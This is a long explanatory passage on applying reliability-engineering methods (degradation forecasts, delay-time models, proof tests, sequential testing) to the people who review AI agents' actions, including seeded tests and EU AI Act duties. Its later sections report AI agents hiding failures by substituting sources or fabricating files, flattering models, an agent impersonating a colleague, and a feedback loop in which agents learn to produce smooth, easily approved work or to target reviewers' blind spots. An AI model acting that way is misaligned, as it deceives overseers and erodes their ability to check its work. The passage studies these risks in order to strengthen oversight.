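*Bayesian updating* combines what is known about the group with one person's own readings. Suppose earlier reviewers lost 0.01 a week on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005 between people. A new reviewer shows no net loss over nine weeks. With a volatility of 0.03, the reviewer's own record gives a rate of zero with a standard error of 0.01 (0.03/√9). The group information is twice as precise, so it gets four times the weight:

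updated rate = (4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0)/5 = 0.008 a week

The reviewer is still at 0.80, so the central forecast of remaining useful life is now 25 weeks. Without data from earlier reviewers, the manager would have concluded that this one will never degrade. If the reviewer still shows no loss after 36 weeks, the earlier data and this reviewer's own record get equal weight, and the estimated rate of loss falls to 0.005.

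The calculation can run continuously. For the gamma process, Xu found a way to summarise current beliefs in a few numbers and update them with each new reading, so the system doesn't have to store or reanalyse the full history. Clark and colleagues describe a study of Florida roads that resembles forecasting for reviewers. Inspectors measured each section's roughness only once a year, and sections fell into groups that wore differently. Adding a section's own readings to what was known about other roads narrowed the forecast of when it would need repair.

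### What engineers have to work with

The Florida study could borrow from a large record of other roads. Engineers often have such records, including data from units they ran until failure. Clark and colleagues give the example of 15 telecommunications lasers, which need more and more current to stay equally bright and count as failed when the current has risen by 10%. They also describe aluminium samples whose cracks researchers measured repeatedly as they grew. One of the main attractions of degradation models is that they can produce a forecast before anything has failed, but someone still has to watch units fail to find out whether the forecasts are right.

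In the illustration, it would be hard to learn the rate of decline from one reviewer. After nine weeks, the standard error of the estimated weekly loss is 0.01, as large as the loss itself, so a declining reviewer would appear steady or improving about one time in six. To get the standard error down to 0.002, the manager would have to watch the same reviewer for 225 weeks, more than four years, but most such reviewers fail within five months. Testing more often wouldn't help, because only a longer period of observation can separate a trend from random movement. All of this assumes perfect readings, and real seeded tests would add sampling error.

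Engineers can also hold the load steady, as a test lab does when it fixes the temperature, or at least describe how the load varies. For a robot whose jobs vary in difficulty, *Prognostic Framework for Robotic Manipulators Operating Under Dynamic Task Severities* (2024) models the difficulty as switching at random between levels, with the arm losing accuracy at a rate that depends on the level. A similar model could cover a reviewer whose agent sends few prompts on some days and many on others. It would require data on how often each kind of day occurs, and that pattern may change with the agent's next release. Jamshidi and Sadeghi note that even finding a person's rate of fatigue takes several experiments in each working environment.

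Finally, engineers often know how the damage happens. Cracks in metal, for example, grow faster as they get longer, and Paris' law relates their growth rate to their length and the stress on the metal. This lets engineers extrapolate from a short record with some confidence. Nobody has an equivalent law for how a code reviewer's detection probability falls, so any forecast beyond the data depends mostly on which curve the forecaster happened to choose.

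### Scoring a forecast

Engineers score a life forecast by comparing it with what happened. If a model predicted in week 10 that a bearing had 12 weeks left, and it failed in week 18, the forecast was four weeks too long. Overestimates usually do more harm than underestimates, so some scores penalise them more heavily. Another measure, the *prognostic horizon*, is how long before failure the forecasts first come within an agreed margin of the truth. If the margin is two weeks and the forecasts get that close six weeks before failure, the horizon is six weeks. That warning is useful only if six weeks is enough time to arrange a repair or, for a reviewer, some practice.

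Evaluation should also score the model's stated uncertainty. If a model gives 90% ranges for 100 reviewers, about 90 of them should fail within their ranges. In the illustration, a model that always gave the range "between week 6 and week 46" would pass this test but be of little use, so the width of the range matters too.

A model can forecast remaining life accurately even if it assumes the wrong degradation process. Park and Bae describe an earlier comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, in which choosing models by how accurately they forecast remaining life tended to pick the wrong kind of process as the record grew longer. That may be acceptable for a pump that keeps doing the same job, but it is riskier for human reviewers, because a forecast based on the wrong cause could fail as soon as the employer changes their bonus or the AI agent they review.

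Acting on a forecast also makes it hard to check. If a manager predicts that a reviewer will fail in week 20 and arranges practice in week 7, the reviewer may never fail, and nobody learns whether the forecast was right. Engineers avoid this problem by running spare units to failure in a laboratory. An organisation could similarly let some volunteers go without practice while they review harmless simulated work, though they might behave differently when nothing is at stake.

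Keeping old forecasts takes little effort. A framework that Roychoudhury and colleagues tested on several industrial systems in 2026 needs only past sensor readings and the remaining-life predictions made at different times. An organisation could keep the same records for its reviewers, with test scores in place of sensor readings.

### The closest thing to a fitted model

No published work appears to have fitted a remaining-life model to people who oversee AI. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, come closest. Their model has two linked equations, one for how much people can do and one for how much they hand to AI. Ability grows with practice and shrinks with delegation. They estimated the rate of forgetting in medicine from the Polish colonoscopy study, where the detection rate without AI fell by 21% of its starting value over about 12 weeks:

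rate of forgetting = −ln(1 − 0.21)/12 = 0.02 a week

At that rate, the detection probability of the reviewer in the illustration falls from 0.80 to 0.60 in about 14 weeks. But the two ends of the Polish study's confidence interval (1.6 and 10.5 percentage points) give remaining useful lives of about 60 weeks and 7 weeks. Even this range assumes that the whole drop was lost skill, even though the workload also changed, and that skill with colonoscopies fades like skill with code.

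Park and colleagues acknowledge that an estimate from a single time point has "zero degrees of freedom". Any curve with one adjustable rate would pass through that point, so the data can't show whether theirs is the right one. They also fitted their model to 102 national averages in school mathematics from 15 countries, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation. This dataset is much larger, but it covers pupils, not reviewers. For any set of starting conditions, the equations give one curve rather than a distribution of failure dates.

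The simulations of tired reviewers don't fill the gap. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* draws its reviewers' abilities from ranges set in advance, such as 80% to 100% for peak accuracy and 40% to 50% for the floor. Turan, who also assumed a fatigue curve, proposes studying real reviewers next. ThirdMind's February 2026 essay, credited to an AI author, asked developers to state their projected oversight capability at 3, 6 and 12 months, but offered no model for producing those projections.

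Existing studies that follow people over time have too few measurements to estimate remaining useful life. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed AI users in three waves, over which the share who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19% to 65%. Three waves give at most two changes per person, which is barely enough to tell whether a trend is linear or curved. The survey also asked people how confident they were in checking the AI's answers, which doesn't show how well they can check them.

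*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes a better measurement: a reviewer's unaided catch rate on planted faults, tested at regular intervals. With the invented rates used here, a standard deviation of 0.005 between people, and sampling error in the tests ignored, testing about 31 reviewers over nine weeks would be enough to estimate the group's average weekly loss to within 0.002. That would put the mean life of a typical reviewer between 17 and 25 weeks. The study would reveal much less about any one reviewer, and it would have to run for months longer to show whether the decline stays linear.

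## How often to test the overseers

An organisation that can't forecast when a reviewer will fail can still test the reviewer regularly. Nowlan and Heap (1978), in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, divide scheduled maintenance into four types of task, two of which are inspections. The first is meant to detect a decline before it becomes a failure, for example by measuring a running pump's vibration. The second is meant to detect hidden failures, for example by starting a standby pump.

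A seeded test can catch a decline in time or limit the damage from hidden failures, but the right interval differs. The interval for catching a decline depends on the length of the warning, while the interval for limiting damage depends on how often hidden failures happen and how long the organisation can tolerate them.

### Catching a decline in time

The *delay-time model* divides a part's life into two stages. The part works normally until it develops a defect that an inspection could find. It then keeps working with the defect until it fails, and the length of this second stage is the delay time. According to Wang's *Delay Time Modelling*, Christer first described the idea in 1976 for building maintenance. Christer and Waller extended it to industrial plants in *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems* (1984).

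Suppose defects arrive at a steady rate a, and inspections come every T weeks and find every defect present. A defect that appears t weeks before the next inspection causes a failure only if its delay time is shorter than t. If F(t) is the chance of that, then:

expected failures between inspections = a × ∫₀ᵀ F(t) dt

If the delay time is always H, and H is shorter than the inspection interval T, an inspection catches only the defects that appeared in the H weeks before it. The share caught in time is therefore H/T. With a delay time of six weeks and a test every twelve weeks, half of the declines become failures before anyone tests for them.

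The delay time is similar to the warning interval on a P–F curve, but Wang points out that it varies from one defect to the next, whereas the P–F method treats the interval as constant. For reviewers, the variation could be large. The reviewer in the earlier illustration loses an average of 0.01 a week, with a volatility of 0.03, and fails at 0.60. If tests can first reveal the decline at 0.66, the warning lasts six weeks on average, with a standard deviation of more than seven weeks.

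The illustration below compares a warning period of exactly six weeks with an exponentially distributed one that averages six weeks. The last column assumes that each test has only a 70% chance of detecting a decline.

| Weeks between tests | Caught in time, warning always six weeks | Caught in time, warning varies | Caught in time, warning varies and tests are imperfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 43% | 32% |
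| 6 | 100% | 63% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 79% | 67% |
| 1 | 100% | 92% | 86% |

Tests are usually imperfect. Wang reports that almost none of the industrial case studies supported the assumption that inspections find every defect.

The delay time also depends on who is looking and how. In Wang's example, a driver gets almost no warning before a corroded bracket breaks and the car's exhaust falls off, while a mechanic who looks underneath could have weeks or months of warning. Similarly, a manager who watches only the override rate may get no warning of a decline that seeded tests would have shown a month earlier.

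Inspecting more often can increase total downtime, because each inspection takes time. In Wang's example, a plant develops two defects a day, and each failure and each inspection causes half an hour of downtime. Weekly inspection gives the least total downtime. Seeded tests have a similar drawback, since every planted command takes up some of the attention the organisation is trying to protect.

### Half the warning interval

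Maintenance engineers often set the inspection interval at half the warning interval. If the warning interval is six weeks and tests run every three weeks, at least one test always falls within it with time left to act, and there is usually time for a second test if the first misses the problem.

Gary West, a maintenance engineer writing for Reliabilityweb, considers this rule suitable for low-risk failures but not for dangerous ones or for unreliable inspections. He recommends a formula from the US Navy's aviation maintenance manual:

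number of tests within the warning interval = ln(P) / ln(1 − θ)

Here θ is the chance that one test detects the decline, and P is the acceptable chance that every test misses it. West's example is a structure held together by 12 hidden bolts, which would take two years to collapse after the first bolt started to loosen. With θ at 0.9 and P at 1 in 100,000, the formula gives five inspections in two years, or one every 0.4 years. The half-interval rule would have given one a year.

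West finds it hard to imagine anyone choosing an inspection with less than a 75% chance of success, but a short seeded test of a reviewer could easily fall below that. Suppose a test has 20 planted items, and reviewers who catch 13 or fewer must practise. If a reviewer's detection probability fell from 0.80 to 0.70, the test would detect the decline only 39% of the time. It would also flag 9% of reviewers who were still at 0.80. To cut the chance of missing the decline to 5%, the organisation would need about six such tests within the warning interval, or one a week if the interval is six weeks.

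The formula assumes that each test has an independent chance of detecting the decline. This is reasonable if a reviewer passed by luck, but not if every planted item is too obvious, because a declining reviewer will then keep passing. The formula also assumes that the length of the warning period is known. In the table above, even perfect weekly tests miss 8% of declines, because some reviewers go from the first detectable sign to failure in less than a week.

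The interval between tests can vary. *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times* (2024) describes a maintenance policy in which engineers schedule each inspection based on how much damage they found at the last one. In the illustration, a manager who wants to keep the chance of failure before the next test below 10% could wait about seven weeks when the reviewer is at 0.80, but only about two and a half weeks when the reviewer is at 0.70. This assumes that the manager knows the reviewer's true level, which a 20-item test can't establish.

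### Failures that have already happened

If oversight can fail without warning, testing can only limit how long it stays failed. Engineers measure this with the average *unavailability*, the share of time a safety device would not work if needed. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* defines it as the probability that the device is in the failed state, averaged over the interval between tests.

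With a constant failure rate λ, the chance that the device has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The chance therefore rises roughly in a straight line from zero just after a test to λT just before the next, and its average is half of that:

average unavailability ≈ λT/2

Suppose a reviewer's oversight fails once every 12 months on average, so λ is 1/12 per month, and the organisation will accept oversight being in a failed state 5% of the time. The test interval is then T = 2 × 0.05 × 12 = 1.2 months. If failures were twice as frequent, the organisation would have to test twice as often.

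Whether 5% is acceptable depends on how many harmful actions arrive while oversight has failed. If ten a month reach the reviewer, about six a year will arrive during failures. If failure lowers the reviewer's detection probability from 0.8 to 0.5, about two more of those six will get through than if oversight were working.

The formula is usually applied where emergencies are much rarer than harmful actions are here. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the rule of thumb that the rate of real emergencies multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1, so that a test finds the fault before an emergency does. For the reviewer, ten harmful actions a month times 1.2 months is 12. A test can't be relied on to find the fault first, so testing has to limit how many harmful actions reach a reviewer who has stopped catching them. A reviewer's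 miss may also go unnoticed, whereas a real emergency reveals a broken valve.

The formula also assumes that a failed device stays failed until someone repairs it. Paroissin and Rabehasaina (2012), in *Passage times of perturbed subordinators with application to reliability*, discuss systems that can cross the failure threshold and recover without repair, and consider counting only the last crossing as the failure. Counting only the last crossing would be a poor choice for oversight, because a reviewer who falls below the threshold every afternoon and recovers overnight lets harm through each time.

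### Failures that tests can't reveal

Most tests can find only some kinds of failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, define *test coverage* as the share of dangerous hidden failures that a test can reveal, and split the unavailability accordingly:

average unavailability ≈ c × λT/2 + (1 − c) × λL/2

Here c is the coverage, T is the interval between ordinary tests, and L is the interval between full overhauls, which find the failures that ordinary tests miss. The illustration keeps the failure rate at one every 12 months.

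| Months between ordinary tests | Coverage | Months between full tests | Unavailability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100% | not needed | 5% |
| 1.2 | 80% | 12 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 12 | 11% |
| 1.2 | 95% | 12 | 7% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 3.6 | 5% |

If ordinary tests miss a fifth of failure types, and only a yearly full test detects those, unavailability rises from 5% to 14% (or 13% without the straight-line approximation). Running the ordinary tests four times as often lowers it only to 11%, and no amount of ordinary testing could lower it below 10%. Raising the ordinary tests' coverage from 80% to 95% reduces unavailability more than running them more often, even at the original interval.

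IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts rarely needed safety functions into four levels by their average unavailability. The lowest level requires less than 10%. A reviewer at 5% would qualify for that level, but one at 14% wouldn't qualify for any.

HSE's example is a shutdown valve that operators can fully close only when the plant stops, every four years. Moving the valve partway every three months cuts its unavailability from 3.2% to 1.5%. But even hourly partial tests would leave it at 1.4%, because they can't show whether the valve closes completely.

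Planted shell commands are a partial test in the same sense. They could show that a developer has stopped reading commands, but not whether the developer would notice a step missing from a long plan, whether anyone is on duty at night, or whether the stop button still works. They also can't reveal an allow-rule that lets harmful commands skip review. An organisation could list the ways its oversight might fail, note which ones the routine test can reveal, and plan a separate check for each of the rest. Some of these checks are quick, such as reading the settings file or pressing the stop button on a test system.

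Test conditions can also differ from real ones. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Testing and Maintenance*, give the example of fire detectors on an offshore platform, which no one would want to test by starting a fire. Cavalcante, Scarf and Berrade (2019), in *Imperfect inspection of a system with unrevealed failure*, argue that a test can probably never reproduce a real emergency exactly. Their examples include fire drills and the Fukushima nuclear plant, whose backup power systems would have passed regular tests but provided no power when the flood came.

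Cavalcante and colleagues modelled a valve whose inspection can pass a failed valve or reject a good one. They found that replacing the valve at a set age, whatever the inspections showed, offset some of the harm from poor inspections. The equivalent for reviewers would be giving everyone some practice each quarter, including those who passed the test. This makes most sense for skill, which fades with disuse.

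### How many planted items a test needs

A test every 1.2 months is useful only if each one contains enough items to show a change. To compare detection probabilities in two rounds of testing, the standard approximation for the number of items in each round is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d₁(1 − d₁) + d₂(1 − d₂)] / (d₁ − d₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). Telling 0.80 from 0.70 requires n = 7.85 × 0.37/0.01, or about 290 planted items per round. Detecting a fall to 0.60 takes about 80 items, while detecting a fall to 0.75 takes about 1,100.

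Few organisations could plant that many. Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day and one in 34 is planted, the proportion at the European airport described earlier. Collecting the 290 answers for the first round would take nearly five months, and the developer's oversight might be failing for most of that time.

The organisation can use fewer test items if it only wants to know whether the reviewer has fallen below a fixed standard of 0.80, because it doesn't need a first round for comparison and can ignore improvements. About 110 items are then enough to detect a fall to 0.70.

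A *sequential test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, reduces the number further by checking the result after every item and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. For the same choice between 0.80 and 0.70, the manager keeps a running score that starts at zero:

- each miss adds 0.41, and each catch subtracts 0.13;
- at 2.77 or above, the manager concludes that the reviewer has declined;
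- at −1.56 or below, the reviewer passes.

Twelve catches in a row are enough to pass, and seven misses in a row to fail. On average the test takes about 50 items for a reviewer still at 0.80 and about 70 for one who has fallen to 0.70. At three planted commands a day, that is roughly 18 to 23 working days, which just fits into 1.2 months. Some tests will run much longer than average, so the organisation should set a maximum length in advance.

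Pooling results across reviewers is another way to get enough items. Ten reviewers with 29 items each provide 290, which the organisation can use to check whether an update to the agent has made everyone's job harder. But pooling can hide one person's sharp decline. If nine reviewers stay at 0.80 and the tenth falls to 0.30, the team's average falls only to 0.75, and the organisation would need about 1,100 items per round to detect that drop.

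A compromise is to apply Bayesian updating, as in the life forecasts, to each individual's score. Suppose past reviewers averaged 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05 between people. That prior carries as much weight as results from about 63 planted items, so a new reviewer who catches 13 out of 20 gets an estimate of 0.76 instead of 0.65. This protects people from being judged on an unlucky week, but it also makes the organisation slower to recognise a real decline, especially if the earlier reviewers did a different job.

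Timing can also help. Lundteigen and Rausand describe *staggered tests*, in which engineers test a device and its backup at the same interval but on different dates. An organisation that tests half of its reviewers in odd months and half in even months has a chance each month to notice a problem that affects all of them, without testing anyone more often. Lundteigen and Rausand add that some engineers consider staggering more interesting in theory than in practice, partly because it is hard to schedule.

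### What testing does to people

Lundteigen and Rausand note that a test can itself introduce faults, through stress on the equipment or a mistake in putting it back into service. In a seeded test, for example, a fictional tumour could stay in a patient's record, or a planted command could run. The software therefore has to withdraw the planted item whatever the reviewer decides, as Anthropic's did in its experiment.

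Tests can also serve as practice. This is good for oversight but complicates forecasting, because the measured rate of decline applies only to people who take the tests. If an organisation cut the tests to save money because scores were steady, it might cause its reviewers' skills to decline. It could measure the effect by testing a randomly chosen half of its reviewers every month and the other half only at the start and end of the year. If the first group did better at the end, the tests were probably acting as training.

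People pay more attention when they expect a test. If tests always come on the first Monday of the month, the scores only show how well reviewers perform on those days. The organisation can avoid this by giving every prompt the same small chance of being a planted one, so that a reviewer who has just seen a test can't assume the next prompt is real. As at airports, the scores will still measure oversight with testing in place, which is the right quantity to track as long as the testing continues.

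Planted items may also be easier to catch than real ones, as projected threats at airports seem to be. If reviewers score ten percentage points higher on planted items, a reviewer needs about 0.90 on the tests to meet a failure threshold of 0.80 on real items. The organisation can estimate the gap by turning real near-misses into test items and comparing scores on them with scores on invented items.

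Frequent testing may also lead reviewers to assume that a real disaster is another drill. This does no harm if they always refuse the action first and learn only afterwards whether it was planted. It is dangerous when a real incident requires more than refusing the action, such as calling a colleague at night or shutting down a service. Separate exercises should cover those steps.

### Pilots, proof drills and the AI Act

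Aviation has one of the best-established systems for testing people who supervise automation. European rules require airline pilots to pass a proficiency check every six months, usually in a simulator, and a line check on a normal flight every year. They must also have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Separate intervals allow for the different rates at which manual practice, emergency skills and everyday conduct can decline. Simulators solve part of the fire-detector problem, since an examiner can simulate an engine failure at take-off without endangering anyone.

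Pilots know when their skills will be checked, so the check measures what they can do more than what they usually notice. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which the automatic throttle malfunctioned and the pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. Htin concludes that people who oversee AI should practise on the specific ways AI fails, such as a diagnostic system inventing a finding. This practice would help them recognise a failure, but only unannounced tests would show whether they were watching for one.

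For AI oversight, Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes a different exercise in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*. In a proof drill, a team picks one recent case that an AI system influenced and tries to reconstruct it from records. The file should contain:

- what went into the system, what came out and what people changed, with times;
- which version of the model, instructions and settings was running;
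- which sources shaped the result;
- who was responsible for the review, and what they checked.

Bouzoukas suggests starting with a 72-hour limit for some kinds of work and making it shorter or longer depending on the risk. If the team can't produce the file, someone takes charge of fixing the gap and the organisation repeats the drill.

A proof drill tests only the records. An organisation could pass one with a complete file showing that a reviewer approved a disastrous command after two seconds. But the drill can reveal failures that seeded tests miss, such as lost logs or nobody knowing who was on duty. Each drill checks one case, so if an organisation can't reconstruct 10% of its cases, a single drill has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and twelve monthly drills have a 72% chance. An organisation could combine the two methods by sometimes choosing a planted item that a reviewer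 missed and checking whether the records explain why.

Some tests should follow events rather than a fixed schedule. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* recommends that company boards treat major model updates, changes of provider and new connections to other tools as possible reasons to reopen an AI system's approval. The same events can make a reviewer's last test score outdated, so a sensible schedule would combine regular tests for gradual decline with an extra round after each major change to the agent, its permissions or the amount of work.

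The EU's AI Act sets no test interval for reviewers. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on them, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Htin is therefore too harsh on the Act as a whole in arguing that laws like this require someone to be present without ensuring that they can do the job. But neither article sets a minimum detection probability. ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard for managing AI, requires competent staff and internal audits at planned intervals, but lets the organisation choose those intervals.

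Most of these legal duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but in June 2026 the European Parliament adopted an amending law, part of the "Digital Omnibus", that postponed them. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, now have until 2 December 2027, and that the human oversight duties themselves are unchanged. AI built into regulated products has until August 2028, and *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year of full effect. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the change mainly gave Brussels more time. Organisations could use the delay to measure their reviewers' baseline before the duties begin.

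### After a failed test

A failed test may be a false alarm. Suppose 10 of 100 reviewers have fallen from 0.80 to 0.70, and all 100 take the 20-item test described earlier. It will flag about four of the ten who declined and about eight of the ninety who didn't, so about two thirds of those flagged will not have declined. The first response to a failed test should therefore be a longer retest. Until the result arrives, a second person can check the reviewer's most dangerous approvals.

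If the retest confirms the decline, the organisation also has to recheck what the reviewer approved since the last good test, because those approvals might include missed harm. With 10,000 actions a month and a test every 1.2 months, that is up to 12,000 actions. On average the failure began about halfway through the interval, so the most recent approvals should be checked first, along with any that could still do damage. Rechecking requires records. The AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, so an organisation that tests once a year and keeps only the minimum could not check half of the period.

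One reviewer's failure can also be a reason to test others. Drent, Kapodistria and Resing (2019) study wind farms in *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities*. When one turbine breaks down, the repair crew can also service its neighbours, and whether it should depends on how long they would otherwise wait for planned service. Similarly, if a reviewer misses a harmful command because the agent's summaries have become misleading, colleagues who read the same summaries probably need a test too, unless one is due within days.

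The remedy then has to fit the cause, and it may work only partly. Engineers call a repair *as good as new* if it restores the part completely and *as bad as old* if it leaves the part no nearer to working properly. Drent and colleagues note that many repairs fall in between, and that a repair can achieve nothing if the engineer misidentifies the cause. A manager would make that mistake by sending a tired reviewer on a training course, or by giving a week off to someone who never learned to read database commands.

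Partial restoration shortens the time until the next failure. The reviewer in the illustration takes 20 weeks on average to fall from 0.80 to 0.60. If practice brings the reviewer back only to 0.70, the next failure comes after 10 weeks on average, so the manager should wait less time before testing after the practice than when the reviewer started at 0.80.

Other repairs follow a rule that Drent and colleagues take from Nakagawa's 1979 work, in which maintenance restores the system fully with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. Suppose practice works for 70% of failed reviewers, and the rest return to work unimproved until the next routine test 1.2 months later. Average unavailability then rises from 5% to about 9% on the same testing schedule. Retesting reviewers before they return to approving dangerous actions would remove most of that increase. The retest would need new items,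 because reviewers who had just practised on the old ones could pass from memory.

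## Where the comparison with physical wear fails

Forecasting, testing and retraining all treat a reviewer somewhat like a bearing, as something whose condition an organisation can measure, predict and restore. The argument for doing so has six premises:

1. Oversight has a state that someone can measure.
2. Past load shapes how that state changes.
3. Records from similar reviewers apply to a new one.
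4. Working conditions stay the same for as long as the forecast runs.
5. The AI doesn't change in response to its reviewers.
6. Reviewers fail independently of one another.

If all of these assumptions held, an organisation could forecast each reviewer's remaining useful life and add reviewers until almost no harmful actions got through. Some methods need fewer assumptions. A seeded test requires only a measurable state, and independence matters only when an organisation relies on one reviewer to catch what another missed.

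### Is there one state to measure?

Two technicians who hold the same sensor to a bearing will get nearly the same reading, but reviewers often disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan measured reviewers' agreement on the risk of the 125 agent actions in the simulation described earlier and found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With two equally common labels, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. When reviewers disagree about whether an action is harmful, nobody can say whether approving it was a miss.

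Developers also review more than one kind of work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* separates the code an agent writes from the actions it takes while working, such as installing packages. The effects of those actions may never appear in the code. Researchers know little about whether developers who read the code carefully also check the actions carefully. A developer could stay good at reviewing code but get worse at reviewing actions, and a single score would not distinguish the two.

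Engineers face a milder version of this problem with a pump, which has a temperature and an oil pressure as well as a vibration level, so they track each one separately. An organisation could likewise keep separate scores for code and commands, and plant only items that nearly everyone considers dangerous, such as a command that deletes a live database. This makes the state measurable for clear cases, as long as the tests don't change how reviewers behave, but it leaves out borderline cases, where judgement may matter most.

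### Does past load shape what comes next?

Load leaves lasting pits in a bearing. It has a less lasting effect on reviewers, because sleep removes much of their tiredness and a new bonus can change their effort within days. If present conditions mattered far more than history, an organisation would learn more from reviewers' current workload and pay than from a count of last year's prompts.

Some of the best evidence that history matters comes from the GitHub reviews, in which approval rates rose with the number of past reviews. Better agents could also explain that rise, so Yu and colleagues looked at people who had reviewed code from at least two agents. These reviewers' approval rates rose by an average of 9.4 percentage points for Codex, 9.8 for Copilot and 8.7 for Devin. If a single agent's improvement had caused the rise, these figures should have differed more. However, all three agents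 could have improved by similar amounts, and Yu and colleagues warn that they had far too little data for a fully controlled comparison.

The premise is probably sound for habituation and the loss of unused skills, which build up over weeks or months. It is weaker for attention during a shift and weakest for effort.

### Do other people's records apply?

People in the same job can work quite differently, unlike bearings of the same type, which come off the same production line. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (HRA stands for human reliability analysis), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2014, describes a simulator experiment with 14 crews from one nuclear plant. In a scenario where some of the radiation readings they would normally use had failed, seven crews found and isolated a leaking steam generator and seven didn't.

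Fourteen identical crews, each with a 50% chance of success, could easily have split evenly, so the split alone doesn't prove that the crews differed. But the recordings and interviews showed that the crews approached the task differently. The experiment gave analysts reason to doubt their common assumption that detailed emergency procedures will keep crews' behavior within narrow limits.

Other people's records can still be useful despite such differences, because Bayesian updating lets a new reviewer's own results gradually outweigh them. But the records have to come from similar work. A rate of forgetting estimated from colonoscopies is a poor starting point for code review, even if the estimate includes many doctors.

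### When the AI changes

Engineers can adjust a forecast when a factory runs its pump harder. Under the standard formula for ball bearings, life in revolutions is inversely proportional to the cube of the load, so doubling the load cuts the life to an eighth. This adjustment, like accelerated testing, works only if the heavier load causes the same kind of damage sooner. If the factory switched from pumping water to pumping acid, acid might leak into the bearing and corrode it, and the formula would no longer apply.

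A busy week is like a heavier load on the bearing, but a new model can be more like the acid because it may make new kinds of error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A reviewer who had spent a year learning to spot destructive commands might have approved every step.

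The same study used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Errors typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run, but their effects became visible much later. If a new agent works for longer without stopping, a reviewer who checks each action separately may become less effective without losing any skill.

The users and their tasks can change too. Anthropic reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. It also suspects that people moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work after the holidays. A trend fitted to December's sessions would have described a different mix of people and tasks from the one in later sessions.

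If new versions of an agent arrive at random, once every 26 weeks on average, a 20-week forecast has a 46% chance of ending before the next version arrives. The chance falls to 33% if the organisation first needs nine weeks of data on the current version.

Some forecasts may still hold after a new model version is introduced, however. Reading a database command takes the same skill whichever model wrote it, and that skill probably fades at much the same rate. An organisation could keep its forecasts for skills like this one and retest only how well reviewers catch the new model's mistakes.

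### When the AI learns from its reviewers

A worn bearing can speed up its own wear by letting the shaft wobble, but it has no effect on the next pump the factory buys. Careless reviewers might affect the next version of their agent. The feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues warn of would run like this:

- tired or disengaged reviewers approve work without checking it;
- developers treat those approvals as evidence of success and use them in training;
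- the agent learns to produce work that is easy to approve, with confident summaries and oversimplified plans;
- reviewers who see such work check even less.

Nobody has to intend this. It can happen whenever developers measure approval but want well-checked, correct work.

An example with invented numbers shows how careless approvals could change what training rewards. Suppose an agent can describe a risky plan either candidly or smoothly. Careful reviewers approve 60% of the candid descriptions and 50% of the smooth ones, because missing details make them suspicious. Careless reviewers approve 80% of the candid descriptions and all of the smooth ones. Training on approvals then favours candour if fewer than a third of reviewers are careless, and smoothness if more than a third are.

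People clearly do approve dangerous actions, as 86% of the testers did in Anthropic's August experiment, but it is less clear how much such approvals shape agents. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often judge agents by how users respond, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show that any company trains on clicks at permission prompts. They also point to a shift towards feedback from AI models, which they think makes human feedback even less dependable as a corrective. The same shift could weaken the loop, since fewer careless approvals would reach the training data.

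Research on chatbots suggests that approval can reward the wrong behavior. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering models endorsed users more often than other people did, and users preferred and trusted those models more. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave good ratings to conversations with Claude in which their beliefs or actions had drifted from reality. Both studies concern what users like, so they are only indirect evidence about how training changes a coding agent.

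Some evidence also suggests that smooth outputs reduce checking. In studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite, users took a fluent style or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

No study appears to have followed the whole loop. Researchers could train two copies of an agent, one on approvals from rested reviewers and the other on approvals from the same people at the end of a long session. If new reviewers then caught fewer planted errors in the work of the copy trained on the tired reviewers' approvals, that would be strong evidence that the loop exists.

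Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that an agent could learn which failures its reviewer tends to miss. They cite experiments by Guo and colleagues in which agents hid failures by substituting sources or fabricating files. Those experiments don't establish that agents choose what to hide by predicting what a particular reviewer will inspect.

If the loop operates, a forecast based on past decline will be too optimistic, because each round of training will make the next decline faster. Careful reviewers would also be harmed, because they use the same agent as everyone else. Developers could weaken the loop by training only on approvals that an independent audit has confirmed. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend auditing approval signals against separate measures of oversight quality.

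### When reviewers miss the same things

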